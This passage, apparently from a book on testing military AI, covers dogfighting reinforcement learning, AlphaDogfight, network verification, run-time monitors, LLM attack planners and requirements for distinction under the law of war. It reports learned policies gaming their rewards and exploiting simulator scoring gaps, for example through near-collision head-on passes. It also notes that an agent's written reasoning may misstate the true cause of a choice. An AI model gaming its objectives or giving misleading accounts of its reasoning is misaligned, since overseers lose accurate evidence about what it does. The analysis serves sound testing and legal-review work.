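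The Lockheed team's reward formulas show how much can depend on one term. One of its programs tried to get behind the opponent, and two others, the "shooters", focused on gun attacks. The next table gives the position-dependent part of each reward when the aircraft's nose points straight at the opponent.

| Position of the aircraft | Program that tries to get behind | Shooters |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent | +1 | 0 |
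| To one side | 0 | 0 |
| Directly in front, nose to nose | −1 | 0 |

The shooters' reward leaves out the angle from the opponent's tail, and the shooters learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. The team wanted this behaviour, but omitting the angle by mistake would have produced it too.

A learned policy may still do something its reward function penalises if it gains more reward than it loses. The component of Lockheed's program that chose between the others lost up to 4 points per step for flying too low, but could gain up to 5 for keeping its guns aimed at the opponent. At 1,100 feet, just above the altitude at which the simulator ended the fight, a good shot still gained a net point. Designers can also withhold a reward for unwanted behaviour. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes an air-combat reward function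 that rewards a missile hit but not ramming the opponent. Another term in the same function rewards getting closer, so the aircraft is still rewarded for approaching the opponent to ram it.

### AlphaDogfight

Eight teams reached the final in August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4, according to DeMay and colleagues. Heron's program then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Banger never fired a shot.

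If the fights were independent, five wins would show with 95 percent confidence only that Heron's program would beat this pilot more than 55 percent of the time. The fights were not quite independent, because Banger changed his tactics and survived longer in later rounds. Lockheed's program had also beaten a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5 to 0, yet it lost clearly to Heron's. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, restricted the claim to "this limited environment".

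One limit of the test was that the simulator gave each program the exact position, speed, attitude and health of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) quoted an Air Force commentator who called the program's aim "superhuman" but stressed that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat, where nobody has perfect information. The organisers tried to show Banger the same data on his display, but he still had to read it and react.

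The simulated gun was another. It fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet, and the damage per second was

(3000 − *d*) / 2500

Suppose an aircraft starts with a health of 1, and its opponent flies straight at it with perfect aim, closing at *c* feet per second. The damage from 3,000 down to 500 feet adds up to 1,250/*c*. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, or about 850 miles an hour, a single two-second pass destroys the target. An attacker holding steady 2,000 feet behind the target needs two and a half seconds to do the same damage, plus the time it takes to reach that position.

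Heron's program used head-on attacks as its main tactic. The Center for Public Integrity reported that it turned towards the enemy at once, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The gun did no further damage inside 500 feet, but the scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe did not penalise near misses.

Human pilots are not allowed to make close head-on gun attacks in training. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), the training rules in force at the time, set a minimum separation of 500 feet for most daytime fighter training. It also required pilots to break off any gun attack inside 9,000 feet if the angle from the target's tail exceeded 135 degrees, where 180 degrees means nose to nose. Since the simulated gun worked only inside 3,000 feet, a pilot who followed these rules could not score from a head-on pass. Air & Space Forces Magazine's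 *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reported that Banger began the match by following the rules, and that the program benefited from the habits the rules had given him.

The rules exist mainly to prevent accidents, but a pilot who destroys an aircraft at close range may also fly into the debris. The simulation gave the programs no reason to avoid debris. Against other software, Heron's program had 213 kills and 16 losses, a ratio of about 13 to 1. If one kill in ten had also destroyed the winner, its losses would have risen to about 37 and the ratio would have fallen below 6 to 1. An air force might accept those losses for a cheap aircraft with nobody on board. The contest could not show whether they would be acceptable, because its score measured success inside the simulator. The Next Web (2020) reported a warning that the program might have exploited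 a "weird digital artifact" there.

### Writing down what must never happen

Testers who cannot define the best manoeuvre can still define some unacceptable ones. The Air Force's training rules already contain limits that translate directly into a specification. For a dogfight without restrictions on manoeuvre, two of them are:

- At every moment, the distance to any other aircraft is at least 500 feet.
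- At every moment, the height above the ground is at least 5,000 feet.

The oracle for a recorded flight then consists of two comparisons, and testers do not need to judge whether any particular turn was wise. The smallest margin also helps them choose what to test next. If one flight comes within 510 feet of another aircraft and a second stays at least 1,900 feet away, both pass, but testers should look for a failure near the conditions of the first.

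An aircraft can satisfy both rules by flying away from every fight, so a requirement also needs a minimum win rate against stated opponents. The rules can also change, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) has since replaced the 2020 edition. Both editions govern training, so an air force has to decide separately which limits apply in war.

Developers can easily overlook a limit that human pilots take for granted. DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put software pilots into a real aircraft. According to *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, programme manager Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron said that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. His team added one before live flights began.

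### Proving a limit for a network

A test checks a limit on the flights that testers try. *Formal verification* tries to prove it for every input in a stated range. Suppose a small network takes an aircraft's height *x* above its minimum altitude, in hundreds of metres, and computes a climb command

*y* = max(0, 3 − *x*) − max(0, *x* − 5)

The property to prove is that *y* is at least 1 whenever *x* lies between 0 and 2. Over that range, 3 − *x* lies between 1 and 3, so the first term does too. The second term is zero because *x* − 5 is negative. The command is therefore between 1 and 3 at every height in the range, including those that nobody tested.

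Each "max" is either on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. For *n* = 300, 2ⁿ has 91 digits, so a verification program has to rule out most cases without examining them individually.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 networks to replace a table that took up about two gigabytes of memory. From the distance, direction, heading and speeds of two aircraft, each network scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties, with mixed results:

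| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | The network does not answer "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Large vertical separation | The network never advises a strong turn | No answer within the time limit, for one network |
| Large vertical separation, after a weak left turn | The network answers "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Counterexample found, for one network |

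The counterexample is as useful as the proof, because it gives developers an exact input to examine.

The first property covers only a narrow case. It applies when the other aircraft is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. The proof rules out one wrong answer in that case, but it does not show that the advised turn avoids a collision or that the network behaves well at 3,000 feet. It also assumes correct inputs. If those came from a camera, justifying the assumption would take something like a perception contract.

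Proofs of this kind assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, both when they run the network and when they search for the proof. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their program used rounded arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found images that changed a classifier's answer even though a verification program had ruled such images out. They tested image classifiers, so their work does not show that any of the ACAS Xu results is false. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a margin between the network's output and any forbidden value. In the small network above, for example, a rounding error of a millionth cannot turn a command of 1 into a descent.

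### Run-time monitors and the X-62A

Lockheed's networks had a single layer of up to 12,288 units, far more than the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. A dogfight also involves thousands of decisions in a row. Instead of proving properties of such a network, engineers can add a *run-time monitor*. This separate component checks a learned function during use and overrides it when a stated limit is about to be broken.

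The F-16's collision-avoidance system works this way for human pilots. It takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft and the pilot does not react. The calculation for a minimum altitude is short. If an aircraft descends at *v* feet per second, the monitor needs *t* seconds to take over, and the recovery then reduces the descent at a rate *a*, the aircraft loses

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

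An aircraft descending at 600 feet per second loses 300 feet in the half second the monitor needs to take over, then about 1,385 feet during a recovery at 130 feet per second squared, or about four times gravity. The total is nearly 1,700 feet, so the monitor has to act at about 6,700 feet to protect a floor of 5,000. At half the speed of descent, it can wait until about 5,500 feet. Engineers can calculate these heights without knowing how the network chose to dive.

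In Air Combat Evolution, people did part of this job. The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified for experiments, and safety pilots on board could independently disconnect the software. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to MeriTalk, the flights took place from December 2022 to September 2023. In the dogfights, the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. It started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the software during these fights, and Hefron said the same of the flights that led up to them.

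If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, which is unclear from the account, the aircraft were 1.1 seconds from collision and 0.85 seconds from the 500-foot limit. A monitor enforcing that limit would have had little time to act, and a human pilot hardly any.

The absence of interventions is encouraging, but it is weak statistical evidence. For a single unchanged system, 21 flights without an intervention would support only the claim that fewer than about 13 percent of flights need one. This system kept changing, so the flights were not 21 trials of the same software. The public results also cover safety but not skill. Hefron declined to say who won, because the results are classified.

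### Altitude and target choice

Engineers designing an altitude monitor can assume that an altimeter measures altitude directly, that physics can be used to predict altitude a few seconds ahead, and that climbing is nearly always a safe response. The monitor can also give early warning, because an aircraft at 6,000 feet has to pass 5,500 before it reaches 5,000.

None of this holds for the rule "never attack an ambulance". No instrument measures whether an object is an ambulance, so the monitor would need its own recogniser, which could make the same mistakes as the one it checks. A wrong choice of target also gives no gradual warning, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Some limits on attacks are still easy to check. For example, a monitor can stop a drone from releasing a weapon outside a stated area, after a stated time or within 500 metres of a hospital on the map. But the map does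 not show whether an ambulance has left the hospital. Checking whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians is harder still, because it requires a legal judgement.

### Planners built on language models

Some companies now let large language models choose actions. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, citing a report in Wired, describes a demonstration in California in which the start-up Scout AI used such models to plan and carry out an attack. After someone entered a command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters drew up a plan and passed tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on an off-road vehicle and on drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, which found an unarmed truck. One drone hit the truck and exploded. No human intervened during the attack.

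Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told Wired that older systems can only follow fixed scripts, whereas his adapts. Its technology chief, Collin Otis, said the software works under defined rules of engagement. These are the company's claims, and it estimates that the system needs at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers such experiments necessary but warns that it is difficult to verify that the models behave reliably. One success against one truck is compatible with almost any failure rate, and the account does not give the number of earlier attempts.

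Such a planner has to be tested differently from a dogfighting program because its plan can be in words. If the order is to destroy a truck at the north end of an airfield, a plan with two drones may be as good as one with three, and the drones can take any of several routes. The planner may also produce a different plan if given the same order again. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that correctness for software agents of this kind is often "distributional rather than point-valued". A tester therefore has to judge a range of outputs, using assertions that allow legitimate variation but still catch real failures.

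An invented requirement for the airfield might read:

> The test shall consist of 299 runs, with the wording of the order, the weather and the position of the truck drawn at random from stated ranges. No plan shall send a drone over the village or name a target other than the truck. In at least 90 percent of runs, a drone shall be in position to attack within 15 minutes.

The first sentence applies to every plan and the second to the whole spread of plans. If all 299 runs satisfy the first, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of plans under these conditions would break it. The wording is random because a planner that chooses the truck when told to "destroy" it should also choose the truck when told to "take it out". This requirement is a metamorphic relation.

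Two planners with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose planner A succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at every order, while planner B always succeeds on nine orders out of ten and always fails on the other. If testers repeat each order eight times, A succeeds every time on only about 43 percent of orders (0.9⁸), while B does so on 90 percent. An army can find out which orders B fails on and stop giving them, but it cannot predict A's failures in this way. Testers should run the repeats on the weapon's own computer, since the drone models discussed earlier answered some questions differently on another machine.

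Huo and colleagues also recommend checking the *trajectory*, the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations, because an early mistake may show only at the end. If each of 40 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious error, about 67 percent of runs will have none. For the attack on the truck, testers could use the record to find whether a failure began with the main planner, a drone's own model or the recogniser. The written reasoning is weaker evidence than the actions, because a model can produce a sensible explanation for a choice that had another cause.

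### The manual's exclusions

The US manual on operational tests of AI, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers neither kind of system discussed in this section. The Department of Defense states that the manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", and promises an update when test procedures for them mature. Language models are a form of generative AI. The law still requires operational testing of major weapons programmes, but testers of the excluded systems do not have the manual's specific procedures to follow.

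Some of those procedures would need a different form. For a dogfighting program, the independent test set that testers withhold from developers would have to contain opponents and starting positions rather than images. AlphaDogfight's organisers gave the teams software opponents to train against before the first trial, which suited a research contest but would make a poor acceptance test. In the final, the teams' programs also had to fight each other.

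The manual will cover only some of the learned functions in many weapons. A drone might use a recogniser trained on labelled pictures and a manoeuvre function trained by trial and error. The manual tells testers to evaluate AI models together with the other models in the system, but it gives procedures only for the recogniser. The manoeuvre function determines the angle and distance from which the camera views a vehicle, so a recogniser that passed its own test can still fail if the drone learns to approach from angles missing from the test images.

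## Turning distinction into a test requirement

A recogniser can correctly label an object as a tank while the tank's crew is climbing out with raised hands. The label does not settle the legal question of whether a weapon may attack at that moment. To test whether a weapon can comply with the law, an army has to turn legal rules into statements that testers can check.

### The rule of distinction

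Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires legal reviews, also contains the rule of *distinction*. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

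Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. These people lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

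Article 57 adds a duty to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the governments negotiating the treaty rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets are military objectives because they considered it unrealistic. The law therefore does not treat every mistake as a violation, and a test requirement can allow a small error rate.

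### The judgements a machine would need

The rule combines several judgements, which call for different kinds of information.

| Judgement | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Is this vehicle a tank or a lorry? | Usually a good image |
| Use | Is this pickup carrying shells or vegetables? | A view of the load |
| Purpose | Will the enemy move a headquarters into this hotel tomorrow? | Intelligence about enemy plans |
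| Location | Does the enemy need this mountain pass to reach the front? | A map and knowledge of the campaign |
| Military advantage | Would destroying this building still help? | The current state of the operation |
| Direct participation | Is this man phoning his family or directing mortar fire? | The content of the call |
| Surrender | Has this soldier stopped fighting and raised his hands? | Usually a few seconds of video |
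| Incapacity | Is this soldier badly wounded or taking cover? | A close view |

The same model of pickup can belong to a farmer, carry wounded soldiers or take part in an assault. Wood (2026) writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and rapid attacks.

Test images are harder to label because an object's status as a military objective can change. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Two photographs of the building taken a week apart could look identical and need different labels. An analyst can label a tank from a picture alone, but a label of "military objective" also needs a date and a reason.

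Surrender is easier to test, because the law protects people who express it clearly. Wood argues that a machine therefore needs to recognise gestures, such as raised hands or a white flag, and does not have to infer what a person is thinking. He points to South Korean guard systems that reportedly recognise several signs of surrender. Testers can stage surrenders with actors. If the system attacked in none of 299 varied cases, the result would support a claim that its error rate is below 1 percent.

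Wood stresses that those who attack wounded soldiers are judged in law on the information reasonably available to them, so an infantryman in a trench is held to a higher standard than a pilot flying over it. He applies the same idea to autonomous weapons, whose distance and sensors determine what they can recognise. But the army buying the weapon chooses its sensors, so it could use a poor camera as an excuse for a low standard. It can avoid this by first deciding which signs of injury the weapon must recognise, and at what distance, and then buying a camera that meets the requirement.

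### Two weapons that verify differently

Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the legal category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that qualifies. He then compares two kinds of weapon.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area and dives onto any radar whose signal matches one in a stored library of enemy air-defence signals. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. People have decided in advance that such radars are military objectives, and the weapon identifies them by the signals that define the category.

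Sari's other example is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a learned target recogniser. In his version, the weapon searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, ranks what it finds, and then attacks. It relies on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones.

Engineers can check whether a signal matches the Harpy's written library, although a civilian radar with a similar signal could also match. Nobody has a written account of the features the learned recogniser uses, so testers also have to find out how often those features lead it to the wrong object.

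### Writing the requirement

Take an invented drone that searches for tanks and attacks them without asking an operator. "The weapon shall attack only military objectives" merely repeats the treaty. If the drone attacked a pickup, testers would have to settle the legal question before they could decide whether it had passed. An army can make the requirement testable in five steps:

1. It limits the targets to enemy tanks, which lawyers have already classified as military objectives by nature. The drone then no longer has to judge use, purpose or location, but it will ignore a pickup full of shells that it could lawfully attack.
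2. It lists the protected categories that need separate tests, such as ambulances, buses and tanks whose crews are surrendering.
3. It sets an area and a time limit. A short limit leaves less time for the situation to change after people last checked it.
4. It sets a maximum *false-engagement rate*, the share of protected objects that the weapon attacks when it encounters them, and the confidence level at which testers must demonstrate it.
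5. It states what the drone does in doubt, for example that it holds fire and reports the object's position.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the number in step 4.

### Fifty targets among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose the drone searches an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are enemy tanks and the rest are civilian. It detects 95 percent of the tanks, mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for tanks, and attacks everything it labels a tank. On average it attacks

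0.95 × 50 = 47.5 tanks and 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5 civilian vehicles

Its precision is 47.5/147, or about 32 percent, so roughly two out of three attacks hit a civilian vehicle. The false-alarm rate is only 1 percent, but there are 199 civilian vehicles for every tank.

For a precision of 95 percent, the number of civilian vehicles attacked, *F*, must satisfy

47.5 / (47.5 + *F*) = 0.95

This gives *F* = 2.5, so the rate is 2.5/9,950, or about 0.025 percent. By the formula for failure-free trials, testers need about 12,000 independent civilian cases without a mistake to support that rate with 95 percent confidence.

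| Required precision | Highest false-engagement rate | Failure-free civilian cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48% | 630 |
| 90% | 0.053% | 5,600 |
| 95% | 0.025% | 11,900 |
| 99% | 0.0048% | 62,100 |

Testers could collect the 12,000 cases from recordings of traffic in a region without tanks, counting vehicles rather than frames. A good recogniser could still fail by chance. If its true rate were 0.01 percent, well under the limit, it would have only about a 30 percent chance of passing.

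Ordinary traffic also contains few of the vehicles that matter most. If one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, the 12,000 cases include only 60 ambulances. Sixty correct results support only the claim that the drone would attack fewer than about 5 percent of ambulances, so the requirement needs a separate test for them. An invented version might read:

> In daylight, within a marked area and for at most two hours after launch, the weapon shall attack only enemy tanks. It shall detect at least 95 percent of them. Testers shall show with 95 percent confidence that the weapon's false-engagement rate is below 0.025 percent for civilian traffic, and below 1 percent each for ambulances, buses, and tanks with surrendering crews. If the weapon's confidence falls below the tested threshold, or if it loses sight of a vehicle before impact, it shall hold fire.

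The limit for ambulances is looser than the one for ordinary traffic, although hitting an ambulance is worse. It was set by what testers can show with 299 cases per group. An army that wanted the stricter limit for ambulances would need about 12,000 ambulance cases.

### Restricting where the weapon is used

The army can also change where it uses the drone instead of changing the recogniser. Suppose it sends the same drone only to a strip behind the front that contains 200 vehicles, 50 of them tanks. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the drone attacks 1.5 civilian vehicles on average, and its precision is 97 percent. For a precision of 95 percent, the false-alarm rate now only has to be below about 1.7 percent, which testers can show with roughly 180 failure-free cases.

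This calculation supports Wood's main argument that distinction governs attacks rather than weapons, and that a system with poor recognition may therefore be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Commanders have to know what the system does badly and keep it away from situations where that would matter. In his view, the possibility that an anti-tank weapon will attack a bulldozer justifies restricting its use but not banning it.

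But the restriction works only if the army knows what is in the area. If a column of refugees adds 600 civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistaken attacks rises from 1.5 to 7.5 and precision falls to 86 percent. The drone's error rate hasn't changed, and its test results would not have predicted the additional mistakes. The two-hour limit helps, as would a second drone that counts vehicles before the attack.

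Wood extends the argument with a hypothetical attack on a command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work in the building. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that it is obligatory unless some other military need outweighs the difference.

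One objection is that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near the target, while the drone selects them as targets. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and makes no choices in the legal sense. The commander directs either weapon at the command centre with the same intent, knowing that civilians will probably die.

That reply is persuasive for one building that people have already identified as a military objective, but weaker for the drone among 10,000 vehicles, because the commander has chosen only a category and an area. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific object about to be attacked. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that a particular vehicle is one and not a lorry. Sari reports that Kwik traces much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons to different views of where an attack begins and ends. The law is much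 harder to satisfy if every shot is a separate attack than if one attack covers the whole mission.

Even on Wood's view, limits on use cannot replace testing, because a commander who has to expect three to five mistaken killings needs a measurement of how often the drone mistakes mops for rifles.

### How much doubt is too much

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Sari summarises their positions:

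| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | Benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, because "more likely than not" means a probability above 50 percent. The drone with 32 percent precision would fail that standard on average. To meet it in the area with 10,000 vehicles, the drone would need a false-engagement rate below about 0.48 percent.

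Some attacks can be much less certain than the average precision suggests. A precision of 95 percent could come from 90 attacks with 99 percent certainty and 10 with 59 percent, or from 80 near-certain attacks and 20 with about 75 percent. Testers therefore also need to check that the drone's confidence is calibrated.

According to Sari, a system applies the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. He adds that a reasonable commander must still find that level acceptable. This approach is sound if the system's confidence is reliable, but the Air Force recogniser of 2021 was overconfident.

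The confidence may also relate to a different question from the legal one. A recogniser may classify an object as a tank with 99 percent confidence but have no estimate of whether the crew is surrendering. If surrender was never one of its classes, it produces no surrender score to compare with a threshold, and designers need a separate check for raised hands.

### What a legal review needs from testers

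Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", so the answer can be a list of conditions. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a review of military AI should identify the conditions of lawful use instead of only permitting or prohibiting the system.

For older weapons, reviewers rely on tests of measures such as accuracy and error rate. Goussac and Liivoja warn that established test methods do not transfer easily to many AI systems, which can be opaque, may fail outside their training conditions, and are open to tampering. For the tank-hunting drone, a reviewer would need at least the following:

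| Legal question | Test evidence |
|---|---|
| Can commanders direct the weapon at military objectives? | Detection and false-engagement rates under realistic conditions |
| Where would its use be unlawful? | The same rates by terrain, weather and traffic, including conditions where it failed |
| Whom might it attack by mistake? | Separate results for ambulances, unknown vehicles and staged surrenders |
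| Does the approval cover the version in service? | Regression results after each change to the model, software or sensor |

Buchan (2026) cautions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that even if a system distinguishes combatants from civilians very well in tests, without a technical explanation its success "may be more luck than judgement". This is too harsh on a well-designed test, because the 95 percent confidence level already accounts for luck if 12,000 civilian cases are independent and representative. An explanation matters more when the weapon is used outside the tested conditions, because test results alone then give little reason to expect the same error rate.

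An enemy can also change those conditions on purpose. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a recogniser mistakes it for a military transport. Recordings of ordinary traffic would not reveal this weakness, so reviewers should ask for tests in which a separate team tries to fool the system.

Buchan suggests strict conditions for any system that technical experts cannot show to be explainable, predictable and secure. The state might allow only defensive use, restrict the weapon to stable environments or keep it under direct human control throughout. If these conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to conclude that the weapon cannot be used lawfully.

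The manufacturer may hold much of this evidence, as Goussac and Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025).

Reviewers also disagree about when they must repeat a review. Australia's official guide extends reviews over an autonomous weapon's whole life, while Buchan considers a new review necessary only after a material change. Changing defensive software so that it pursues an enemy on the enemy's own networks would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Retraining is harder to classify, but counting new failures among protected vehicles would help reviewers decide.

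More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such weapons reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Because most reviews are secret, outsiders can rarely check what error rate a state accepted.

### Judgements beyond recognition

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that some of the judgements in distinction involve more than recognising objects. Wood lists the lawyer Elliot Winter, for a 2020 article, among those who doubt that machines can pick up the subtle cues that separate civilians from combatants. He also cites Winter as saying that machines can already match clothing to a uniform. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the judgements that go beyond recognition, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform.

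For these wars, Wood proposes a conservative rule under which the weapon treats each person as a civilian until it detects that person using a weapon against friendly forces or protected people. It would not identify lookouts or people who lay bombs as targets, but he expects it to attack few people wrongly.

This rule is more useful than a general instruction to identify fighters because testers could turn it into staged scenes. But Wood notes that civilians in a collapsing state may have to carry arms, and a shopkeeper firing at looters can make the same movements as a fighter firing at soldiers. Telling them apart requires information about whom they are firing at. Testers should therefore include pairs of scenes in which the movements are the same but only one person is a lawful target. If the recogniser gives the same output for both, it lacks information needed to apply the rule.

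The ICRC goes further and holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. According to Sari, the ICRC's position requires whoever activates an autonomous weapon to assess in advance every possible strike in the area and period of use. Sari objects that no specific target exists at activation, so nobody can finish verifying the target at that point. He argues that the ICRC's view, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

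Sari reads the treaty as specifying who is responsible for verification, but not as reserving each step to a human. A machine may carry out a step if it meets the standard the law sets for people. If human operators can feasibly verify a target with greater confidence, they must take part, all else being equal. He accepts an exception when the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the gain in protection.

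This lets tests help resolve much of the dispute, since testers can measure whether an operator's check reduces errors and how many seconds it takes, but tests cannot determine how long a delay is justified to prevent one mistake.

### Who sets the error rate

Neither Article 48 nor Article 57 contains a permitted error rate. Sari considers the search for one fixed threshold misguided, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk of a mistaken attack. But officials still need to set a number before a test starts, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick one that the weapon has already met.

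Engineers can report which error rates are achievable, but they have no special authority to decide how many civilian vehicles an army may hit. A legal review cannot create the missing standard either. Goussac and Liivoja describe it as a procedure that applies existing law and cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses it should forbid.

The state could set a maximum false-engagement rate for each protected category before testing, and commanders could apply stricter limits to particular missions. Testers would give commanders the measured rates at several confidence thresholds and the conditions in which each rate applies. Commanders could then estimate before launch how many civilian vehicles the drone would attack. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would attack about ten in the area with 10,000 vehicles, but on average only 0.15 in the strip with 200. Buchan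 likewise sees legal reviews as a way to tell commanders how they can use complex systems lawfully. Monitoring civilian harm, as Kwik proposes, would then show commanders whether the measured rate still holds.

Commanders might treat the state's maximum as a target. Passing the test does not by itself make ten mistaken attacks acceptable, and the duty to do everything feasible still applies to each mission.

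### Human performance as a standard

Wood suggests that a machine should identify enemy uniforms at least about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation. The argument for this standard is that the law allows soldiers to make honest mistakes, and if a machine makes fewer of them, requiring it to be perfect could lead to more civilian deaths.

The standard that a weapon must distinguish civilians from combatants "as well as a human" is ambiguous, and it also ignores how often an army uses the weapon. If a machine's error rate is half a soldier's but it encounters ten times as many civilians, it attacks five times as many by mistake.

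It also ignores that copies of one model share their errors, so the mistakes can pile up in one village on one day.

The best available alternative may be a human assisted by software. In the Army's 2021 test of Maven, analysts did better with the software's help than without it. If a similar combination is feasible in an attack, the duty to verify favours using it, even if the machine alone performs as well as an unaided soldier.

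Human performance is still useful as a minimum. A machine is hard to justify if, in the same conditions, it makes more mistakes than the soldiers it replaces and offers civilians no compensating benefit. But even this comparison takes a long time when error rates are low. At five seconds per image, one gunner would need almost 17 hours to look at 12,000 civilian vehicles.

### The review conference of November 2026

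States could settle some of these questions by treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

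The group's draft text of June 2026 comes closest to a test requirement. As Sari describes it, the draft provides that the critical functions of autonomous weapons should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari concludes that much work remains to turn such principles into concrete standards and performance requirements.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules relatively soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention require consensus,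 so a single state can block them.

None of these press accounts mentions an agreement on test methods, error rates or the evidence a legal review must contain. Unless the experts add such details by 2028, each state will decide for itself what "adequately reliable" means. One state could accept a false-engagement rate of 1 percent while another insisted on 0.025 percent, and both could claim to follow the same text.

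## Turning proportionality into a test requirement

A drone can correctly identify an enemy tank and still have to hold fire because a full school bus has stopped beside it. The rule of *proportionality* in Additional Protocol I forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property.

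EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the proportionality rule covers only harm incidental to an attack on a military objective. An attack aimed at civilians breaks the rule of distinction however few people it hurts. As with distinction, the assessment depends heavily on what counts as one "attack". The assessment of ten strikes that each kill three civilians can change if the army treats them as a single attack that kills 30.

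### Why the outcome cannot be the oracle

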